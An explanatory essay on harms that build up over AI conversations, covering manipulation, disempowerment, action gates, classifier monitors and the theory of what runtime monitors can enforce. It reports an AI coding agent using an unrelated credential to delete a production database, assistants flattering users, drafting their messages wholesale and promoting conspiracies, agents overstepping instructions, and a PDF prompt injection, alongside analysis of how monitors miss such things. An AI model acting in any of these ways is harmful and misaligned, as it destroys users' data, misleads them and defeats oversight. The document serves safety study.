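# Harms from AI that build up through conversation, with no discrete action to block

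## Conversational influence and when it is a harm

Conversational influence is the effect that talking with an AI system has on what a person believes, values, depends on or decides. Much of it is welcome, since people ask chatbots for explanations, second opinions and advice because they want to think or act differently. But some of it leaves them worse off, and often no one can identify the message that caused the harm. Many AI safeguards inspect one reply or one action at a time, so they can miss this kind of harm.

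In a composite case, a person brings more and more of their private life to an assistant over several months. At first it helps them word a difficult message to a sister. Later it writes whole messages, which the person sends unchanged. When a friend cancels dinner twice, it calls the friend toxic. When the person floats a plan to quit their job, it endorses the plan. A reviewer who saw any one of these replies alone would probably let it through, since people often draft letters for each other and take sides about friends. Similar replies occur in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, describes exchanges in which the assistant supplied ready-to-send romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more per conversation, including emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In others it pronounced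 absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic". Harm of this sort is diffuse, meaning that it consists of many small influences, none of which is by itself the harmful event.

By contrast, a single action caused the harm in an accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding tool deleted the company's live database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. The tool had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that turned out to hold customer records. The deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, reports a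 30-hour outage. Railway later said that it had restored the data.

The first case involves a chatbot, which only replies with text, and the second involves an agent, which runs on the same kind of language model but can also search files, run code and log in to other services for the user. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as sending an email or executing a command. An action gate checks a proposed action and allows, denies or escalates it before it takes effect. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway's setup ran the deletion without asking for confirmation, so a gate could have stopped it at that moment. The months of conversation contain no such moment, because the assistant only produced text, and the user sent the messages, dropped the friend and resigned.

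Without an event to point to, everything turns on which influence counts as harmful.

### Manipulation, tested on one chatbot

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or intends, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is the kind people object to, but definitions differ on what makes it objectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) objects to circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion requires evidence that survives the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full understanding. The report also covers persuasion that some would regard as neutral or beneficial, because the boundary between such persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw.

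A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory is a good test case because most people approve of the result and can focus on the method. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with believers using evidence tailored to each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the drop lasted at least two months. *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset, but adds that the researchers' corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

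**Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that a manipulated person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes theirs as an especially influential version of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. By that standard the debunking chatbot does not seem to manipulate anyone, since the person reads every claim and can answer back. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden. It might be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was generated. If it is the last, a chatbot posing as a human expert manipulates even when everything it says is true. Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested something close to this with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large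 Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and found that the debunking still worked when participants took the AI for a human. The account also excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people commonly call manipulation, because the target can plainly see them.

Manipulation is sometimes defined as influence that bypasses reason. On a strict reading, this covers only influence that produces behaviour with no deliberation at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising to do. A chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories is clearly not manipulative by this standard. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the debunking conversation in eight ways, and the work on this design points to relevant facts and evidence as the main ingredient. Unfortunately, the strict reading also excludes almost everything else, including guilt trips. A looser reading counts any non-rational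 influence as manipulation, so the verdict on a conversation can change from one sentence to the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) coded transcripts for rhetorical strategy. They contain arguments from evidence, but also reassurance that scepticism is understandable and the reproach that unfounded theories disrespect victims' families. If the reproach is manipulative, then perhaps so are graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises.

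**Exploiting weakness.** The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Under this definition, a chatbot that used a believer's loneliness to win agreement would be manipulative. The experimental chatbot mostly would not be, though building rapport to lower someone's defences comes close. It is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. The wish to be liked might be one, but openness to evidence presumably is not.

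Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale among people assigned the debunking chatbot and rose by 13.6 points among those assigned the promoting one. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Participants' own impressions gave them no protection, since they rated the promoting chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking one, and about equally unbiased.

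An automated fact-check rated 26.5 per cent of the promoting chatbot's claims as false, against 11.8 per cent of the debunker's. When the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to argue only with accurate information, debunking worked about as well as before, while promotion lost roughly two-thirds of its effect but still raised belief by 4.6 points. So deception explains most of the gap but perhaps not all of it, and a selection of largely accurate statements can still lead someone towards a falsehood. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, so the damage was reversible, at least within the session.

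The best working definition, close to Rudinow's, is therefore that manipulation is influence that works either by deceiving people or by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Philosophers dislike this "either-or" form because it leaves open what the different kinds of manipulation have in common. For people grading transcripts, that matters less than being able to identify which feature of a reply drew the complaint.

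An algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever holds users' attention may settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person used them, even though nobody chose them. One could conclude either that manipulation doesn't require intent or that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk favours a criterion of indifference, under which influence is manipulative if its method is used regardless of whether it reveals reasons to the person. This is practical because investigators can find out what developers optimised a system for more easily than what, if anything, the system intended.

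### Disempowerment: what happens to the person

None of these accounts fits the opening case well. Anthropic, which develops Claude, observes in its summary of the conversation study that the users were not passive victims. They asked "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and Claude complied. Manipulation can also occur without harm. Someone might manipulate a friend into keeping a resolution to leave an abusive partner, and the friend would be better off.

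Sharma and colleagues start from the outcome instead. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes inauthentic value judgements (ones untrue to their actual values), or acts out of line with those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. "Situational" means the standard is relative to circumstances. A prisoner, for example, has little freedom but can still understand the situation and act from their own values within it.

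The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort their picture of reality by leading them to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it shelters endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but be pressured, without noticing, into ranking economic need above protection, against their own values. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest but, being short of time, ask the assistant to draft a public comment that fails to express their position. The example also works with the politics reversed.

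The definition classifies the conspiracy chatbots the way most people would want, because debunking makes beliefs more accurate and promotion makes them less accurate. But it doesn't consider how beliefs were changed. A lie that happened to leave someone with truer beliefs would not count as a distortion of reality, which is a reason to keep manipulation as a separate test. The clause about authentic values is also harder to apply than the one about beliefs. People can legitimately change their values through conversation, so applying the clause means deciding whether someone was convinced or worn down, which again requires a way to identify manipulation.

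A transcript also rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rate transcripts for disempowerment *potential*, meaning the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes the patient's understanding of the illness, so the potential is always present, but whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient would consider their interest. Sometimes a conversation does contain signs of actual harm. Some users sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because a person who regrets a message has no particular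 reason to return and tell the chatbot.

On this view, deference is not a harm in itself. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and adults sometimes knowingly hand authority to others. Losing a skill is not a harm in itself either. Few people can now navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation gets them where they want to go just as well. The loss matters when the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, judging by one's own values or acting on them. Someone who can no longer spell unaided has suffered a minor loss compared with someone who can no longer tell, without asking, whether a friend has wronged them.

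Reliance, meaning continued dependence on a model for company, judgement or skill, also becomes a harm when it leaves the person worse off. This definition covers more than disempowerment. A person may understand their circumstances and act on their values but still be lonely. Sharma and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the world fails to match what someone values, so their measure would miss this loneliness even if a chatbot contributed to it.

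The diffuse cases are serious because influence can compound. A person who acts on a distorted belief changes their own situation, which then shapes their next decision. In the opening case, by the time the person planned to resign, they were no longer speaking to the friend who might have questioned the plan.

### How to read the evidence

Records of what people discuss with chatbots cannot by themselves show that a chatbot changed anyone, because heavy users may have been lonely, suspicious or indecisive before they started. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people to different conversations. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so a later difference between them is evidence of an effect. What the comparison means depends on the design of the control group, which is the group that does not get the treatment.

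Costello and colleagues used two control groups in their experiments on conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. One group chatted with the AI about something unrelated, to control for the effects of talking to a chatbot and answering the same question twice. The other read a fixed list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the unrelated chat and by 5.6 points relative to the list. The second figure is more relevant to conversational influence because it measures what the dialogue added to facts that people could have read.

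Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary between people, and the conversion is a division:

effect in SDs = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 SD moves a person from the middle of the control group to above about 64 per cent of it. The size of an effect in SDs also depends on how spread out the answers are. In the Trump experiment, belief in the theory that participants had put in their own words fell by 6.95 points, or 0.38 SD. Belief in a general statement about a cover-up fell by 6.96 points, but this was only 0.27 SD because answers to that question varied more. A large effect in SDs may therefore partly reflect a sample of people whose answers were similar at the start.

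Percentage points are easier to picture. They give the change in the share of people who hold a view. They differ from percentages, so the fall of 12.1 points in the experiment on promoting conspiracies was a 22 per cent reduction, because belief started at 55. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the same results in several units. One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, which was about half a point on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the question. Eight weeks of covert steering moved them by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 17 to 25 points for the open conversation and −1.6 to 3.7 points for the covert steering. On that measure,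 the true effect of the covert steering could be zero.

All of these figures are averages, so a small effect could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people changed drastically. The full distribution is needed to distinguish the two. In the experiment where a chatbot argued either for or against conspiracy theories, the mean shifts were similar, but 16 per cent of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those the chatbot urged to believe.

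## How action gates work and what they catch

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent is about to pay a supplier $500. The language model cannot move money, so it produces a tool call with the amount, currency and recipient, and other software makes the payment. An action gate adds a hook, which is code that intercepts every tool call and holds it until a decision comes back on whether to allow it.

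Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one such gate in detail, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a digitally signed file that identifies the agent and lists what it may do and within what limits. The gate compares each tool call with the passport and with a policy, meaning a set of written rules for that type of action:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P the passport and Π the policy. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate) and L is a signed log entry. For the $500 payment, the algorithm runs like this:

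1. Check that the passport is active. If not, deny.
2. Check that the passport lists payments among the agent's capabilities. If not, deny.
3. Look up the policy for payments. If there is none, deny.
4. Compare the passport's assurance level, which reflects how much verification stands behind the agent, with the minimum in the policy. If it is too low, deny.
5. Test each rule in the policy. One rule compares the amount with the agent's limit per transaction. If the limit is $100, deny.
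6. If the passport requires human approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

The $500 payment fails at step 5, so no money moves and no person sees the request. If it had passed, step 6 might have sent it to a manager, although the software published with the specification does not yet implement escalation. Either way, the log records the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds.

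No language model takes part in these steps, so the same inputs always produce the same decision and persuasion cannot change it. Uchibeke's company, which develops the Passport, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one. This is good evidence that persuading the model does not help an attacker get past the gate. But because the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, the result does not show whether the rules can block bad payments while allowing good ones.

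### Where the gate has to stand

A gate only works if it checks the final version of an action while there is still time to stop it. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, define the execution boundary as the last point at which a proposed action can be denied before it has an outside effect. An approval given earlier may no longer be valid. For example, the recipient of a payment could change after a manager agreed to it, or the evidence behind the approval could expire. Their scheme therefore ties each permission to one fully specified action and lets the agent use it once. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded.

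The definition covers only the types of action and routes that the designer declared. If the purchasing agent can also write a program that contacts the bank directly, even a perfect gate on the payment tool will not stop that program.

Computer security has dealt with this problem for more than fifty years. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how US Air Force staff with different security clearances could share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user who could write programs to change the operating system and switch off its controls. Anderson's panel thought that adding security to existing systems could not solve this, and warned that a failed attempt to break into a system did not prove it secure. The resulting design idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse thoroughly.

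In an AI agent, the untrusted program is the language model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a "Command Gate" that limits the model to a finite list of action types. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies each proposed action, and trusted software carries out the allowed ones. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker hides text in a PDF that instructs the agent to email out a private key. The model may follow the instruction and propose the email, but the gate denies it. By the paper's theorem, if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to run.

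### Rules, people, classifiers and paths

Fixed rules like the Passport's are predictable, but someone has to write them in advance, and many dangerous actions look ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The Passport's first version evaluates each call independently, so an agent could exceed a limit on total spending by making several small payments. Uchibeke's draft of the next version adds running totals.

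Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalise this idea by applying policies to the whole path of actions an agent has taken:

policy(agent, path so far, proposed next step, shared record) → a number from 0 to 1

In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, a gate scores each proposed step by the probability that it would break a policy, given the agent's earlier steps and a shared record of what other agents in the organisation have done. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but reading the database and then sending the email may leak data. One of their policies scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If that was level 3 on a scale that ends at 5, the score is 0.6. An ordinary list of permissions is a special case based only on who is asking and what type of action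 they want. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. There is also a proven limit on what such a gate can enforce, even if it has a record of the whole path.

The most familiar alternative is to ask a person for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default before it ran commands or changed files. A person can weigh circumstances that no rule covers, but only if they read the request and it contains what they need to know.

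A classifier, a model trained or instructed to sort actions into safe and unsafe, can review actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Other actions, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

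On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

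### How well gates do their own job

The largest comparison between people and a classifier comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic was reporting on its own product and arguing for a change to it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

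The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The share that testers caught fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who see many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a question seems worth their attention. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also point to time pressure and information overload. Repeated approval may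 therefore reflect a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate that refers more actions to people can be less safe, because each referral uses up reviewers' attention. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's rates, a fresh reviewer who sees ten dangerous commands would stop 1.7 of them on average, while a tired reviewer who sees 30 would stop 1.5.

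The 13.6 per cent figure may not reflect human judgement in general, because the testers were not protecting their own work and the dangerous command was a single exception among routine ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. Short sessions, readable prompts and frequent problems probably all helped. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since some of the excessive actions in Yan's study were mild (most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport). Still, the gap suggests that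 the effectiveness of human approval depends heavily on how a system presents its requests.

Yan let a separate group set standing rules in advance, and the results were worse. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned, and those who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

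The classifier did worse in an outside test. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran Claude Code's auto mode on 682 coding tasks designed to go wrong, with a model from Z.ai as the agent and one from OpenAI as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent when the agent ran without approval. The substitute models may partly explain this poor result. But a command's wording may not reveal its effect, and this was a problem for all the gates they tested that judged actions from text. For example, the command "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project file contains, so it might delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the danger was visible in the command.

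The gate that Wu, Chen and colleagues built runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a reviewing model what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects the change. With this gate, harm fell to 6.7 per cent. Better evidence can therefore improve gates a good deal, at least where software can observe and reverse the harm.

### What the designers leave out

The designers of these systems say that the systems do not cover what a model tells a person. Uchibeke writes that the Passport "evaluates actions, not content" and places text shown directly to the user outside its scope. Bhattarai and Vu call their theorem "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The model can still suggest something unsafe, and a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. Bhattarai and Vu's wider design puts security labels on the channel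 that carries replies to the user. The labels can keep confidential files out of a public chat, but they do not test whether a reply is misleading or flattering.

Gates also take the user's wishes as given. *From Intent to Execution Grant* starts from a structured statement of what the user wants and does not establish that the statement is right. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages for signs of consent, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This is sensible protection against a rogue command, but if an assistant has spent weeks talking someone into a plan, the classifier sees the person's instruction to go ahead and not the assistant's arguments for it.

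Even if the assistant in the opening case could itself send the message to the user's sister, an action gate would allow it, because the user is authorised, the recipient is permitted and the request is explicit.

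## Why a gate cannot enforce a limit on accumulated influence

A developer could try to close this gap with a rule about influence itself. For example, the rule could forbid the assistant from moving a user's opinion on a political question by more than a set amount, or from leaving users more dependent on it than they would otherwise have been. Gates reliably enforce spending limits, but a limit on influence is a different kind of rule. Long before chatbots were common, computer scientists worked out why gates cannot enforce rules of this kind.

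### What a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules software can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it just before it breaks one. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way, and so do action gates. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far and of the step it is about to take. It has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that any rule it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

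1. The rule judges each run on its own, where a run is one sequence of steps that the program takes. A system complies if every run it can produce complies.
2. No later step can repair a violation. The monitor cannot let a bad step through in the hope of a better one, because the program might stop before the better one arrives.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, so there is a moment at which the monitor can act.

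Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, a narrower meaning than "safety" has in everyday use. If a run violates a safety property, anyone following that run alone can recognise the violation at some point during it. If a rule is not a safety property, no monitor of this type can enforce exactly that rule, however much memory it has.

A gate can enforce access control because a violation occurs at a specific moment, when someone attempts an operation without the right to perform it. For example, an agent with a $100 limit violates that limit by attempting a $500 payment.

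A gate that watches a single run of a program cannot enforce a rule about information flow, which restricts what people can infer about a secret by observing a system. Suppose the secret is either yes or no, and a program prints the number 1. An observer learns the secret if the program would have printed 0 for the other answer, but learns nothing if it would have printed 1 either way. The run is identical in both cases, so watching it cannot show whether the secret leaked.

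The availability rule "nobody waits forever" has no moment of violation, because however long someone has waited, the program might still serve them at the next step. A maximum waiting time is a safety property, because it is violated at the moment the wait passes the limit. A monitor can enforce that limit if it is counted in program steps, but not if it is measured in seconds, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.

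### Rules about many runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to rules that apply to a whole set of runs, such as a limit on average response time. Suppose the average over all runs must not exceed one second, and one run takes three seconds. If nine other runs take 0.5 seconds each, the average is 0.75 seconds and the system complies. If they take 0.9 seconds each, the average is 1.11 seconds and the system breaks the limit. The slow run is the same in both cases, so whether it is acceptable depends on the other runs.

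Two runs can be enough to show that a program violates some hyperproperties. If the program receives the same public inputs in both runs but prints different outputs when the secret changes, the pair reveals the leak. Slow responses are evidence that a program's average response time over all runs exceeds a limit, but no finite number of them can prove it, because enough quick responses could follow to bring the average back under the limit.

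This remains the standard view of information flow. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), an overview of the field, starts from the point that such requirements call for comparing runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents. In its main example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when the same busy slot is a confidential job interview. Slots 10 and 11 are both free, so either offer is fine on its own, and only a comparison shows that the hidden reason affected the offer.

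A violation requires two runs, so any single run complies with the rule. A monitor that evaluates runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag anything, whatever model or method it uses.

Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as monitors, running each of ten scheduling scenarios three times. When the models checked the assistant's actions one by one, eight never blocked the leak. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3 of 30 trials, but it also blocked a harmless version once. All nine reliably stopped an openly forbidden action, so they were not approving everything. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

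### Influence is a comparison

Harmful influence has the same structure as the leak:

influence = what the person believes now − what the same person would otherwise have believed

A transcript may contain evidence about the first term, since people often tell a chatbot what they think, but it cannot contain the second. Someone who announces after two months of conversation that they are resigning might have resigned anyway, or might have resigned sooner if the assistant had not calmed them down. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about isolation, which may be a result of using an assistant, a reason for using it, or both.

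Influence is harder to measure than a program's leaks, because an engineer can run the program again with a different secret, but nobody can rerun a person's last two months without the chatbot. The conversation record also misses part of the outcome, because the user's beliefs change elsewhere too, such as when they talk to a colleague or read the news.

A rule about the state users end up in also has no step after which the harm can't be repaired. In the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, a corrective second conversation undid the damage. A monitor that stopped everything after the first conversation would have prevented that repair.

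One chat is weak evidence of whether a model is slanted. Suppose people often ask an assistant about a contested policy, and each answer leans slightly to one side or the other. A balanced model favours side A in 50 per cent of these chats, and a slanted model in 60 per cent. Suppose also that an answer favouring side A reads the same whichever model wrote it.

A reviewer who starts with even odds and reads one chat that favours side A should raise the probability that the model is slanted from 50 to only 54.5 per cent. Blocking every such chat would block half of what the balanced model writes, and blocking none would do nothing to stop the slanted one. Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that behave randomly. For any single observation, they can construct a harmless system and a leaky system that could both have produced it. A monitor that sees only that observation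 will therefore be wrong about one of the two systems, whether or not it raises an alarm.

More chats do help. A standard formula gives the number needed to distinguish a rate of 60 per cent from a known rate of 50:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a balanced model as slanted, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slanted one. If researchers don't know the balanced rate and have to measure it in a separate set of chats, they need about 388 chats in each set. The calculation assumes that the chats are independent and correctly classified, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

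Few people discuss one policy with a chatbot 194 times. A gate that kept each user's history might have ten relevant chats per user. If it raised an alarm whenever six or more favoured side A, it would flag 63 per cent of the slanted model's users, but also 38 per cent of the balanced model's. Pooling chats from many users would provide enough data, but the monitor would then be auditing the model rather than gating a conversation. Even a conclusive audit would come after users had read the chats, and it would not identify which ones to block. Of 194 chats with the slanted model, about 116 would favour side A instead of the 97 expected from a balanced model, and nothing distinguishes the 19 extra chats from the rest.

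A strong slant is easier to detect than one that is weak in each conversation and adds up over many. If a model favoured side A in 95 per cent of chats, nine chats would usually be enough to reveal it, and one person's history might contain that many.

### Filtering messages and remembering history

A gate can also act on messages, because a chatbot's reply passes through the developer's servers before anyone reads it. Software can block, delay or rewrite the reply there, which is a good way to enforce rules about individual messages. For example, a filter can stop an assistant from inventing a quotation or threatening a user who wants to log off.

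A monitor that can rewrite output can also enforce more rules than one that can only stop it. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that monitors which can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, such a monitor could hold back a payment until a confirmation arrives. In a chat, the equivalent would be to hold back a one-sided answer until the model has added the opposing case. But the monitor still works on one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a rule about the relationship between runs, such as their example that a system's cryptographic keys must be evenly distributed across all its runs. A single key cannot show whether the keys are evenly distributed, just as a single chat cannot show whether 60 per cent of chats are slanted.

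Rules about content are also weak because someone or something has to judge what a message means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a daily cap on transfers, which software can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which requires a fallible judge. Once that judge is making the best use of its information, it can miss fewer violations only by wrongly blocking more messages. Combining several judges helps only if they add information.

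A gate can greatly reduce the useful work an agent completes. Ray put a small language model in front of a tool-using agent to judge its actions, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. But the judge blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A larger judge intervened in only 12 per cent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded. These tests involved attacks on agents, and there is little reason to think unfair flattery is easier to recognise.

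Another objection is that a gate can keep a history of past actions. Schneider's monitors do, and one of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Gates often need such a history. In one experiment by Pandey and colleagues, an agent disclosed more of a user's calendar than the user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose left 20 failures, while one that added up the disclosures left none and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs used as a check.

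*Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (Stewart, 2026) gives a similar example from hiring. A company requires a protected group's pass rate to be at least 80 per cent of the majority's at each of three stages. Every stage just meets the standard, but the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Software that multiplied the three ratios would detect this shortfall.

In both cases the record contains the quantities to be combined, such as disclosures or pass rates. Influence has no comparable unit. Ten flattering replies may have had no effect on a user's beliefs, or a friend may have since undone it. Designers can try to estimate the hidden total instead. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) proposes a safeguard that infers the state of the user's relationship with the chatbot at each turn and takes possible futures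 into account when choosing replies. That could well produce better replies, but any limit it enforced would apply to its own estimate, not to the actual influence. Even for agents, whose actions are easier to record, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors guarantee safety only for one step or a short stretch of steps.

Taking memory away from the chatbot does not remove the problem either, because the user still remembers the earlier sessions. Stewart suggests that checks on individual actions may be enough for systems that only advise, do no planning and keep no memory between sessions. This seems too optimistic when the harm comes from accumulated influence.

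The remaining option is a monitor that compares runs while they happen. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build one when the number of runs is known in advance and they all run in parallel. When runs arrive one after another with no fixed limit, as chats do, the paper shows that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and it offers methods for restricted versions. But even a perfect comparison of transcripts would only show how the assistant behaved towards different people. Measuring its effect on them would require information about the people.

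Some forms of influence may be easier to prevent than to detect. Pandey and colleagues point out that the scheduling assistant cannot leak the reason for a meeting if the part of the system that writes the offer never receives that reason. Similarly, an assistant with no access to a user's political views or past confessions cannot tailor its arguments to them. But the user would lose some useful personalisation, and the assistant could still slant everyone's answers in the same direction.

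### Proxy rules and what they miss

When a monitor cannot enforce the rule people care about, designers can give it a proxy, which is an enforceable substitute. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file is a proxy for keeping the file's contents secret, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always carries this risk, and that in the extreme case it would forbid the program to run at all.

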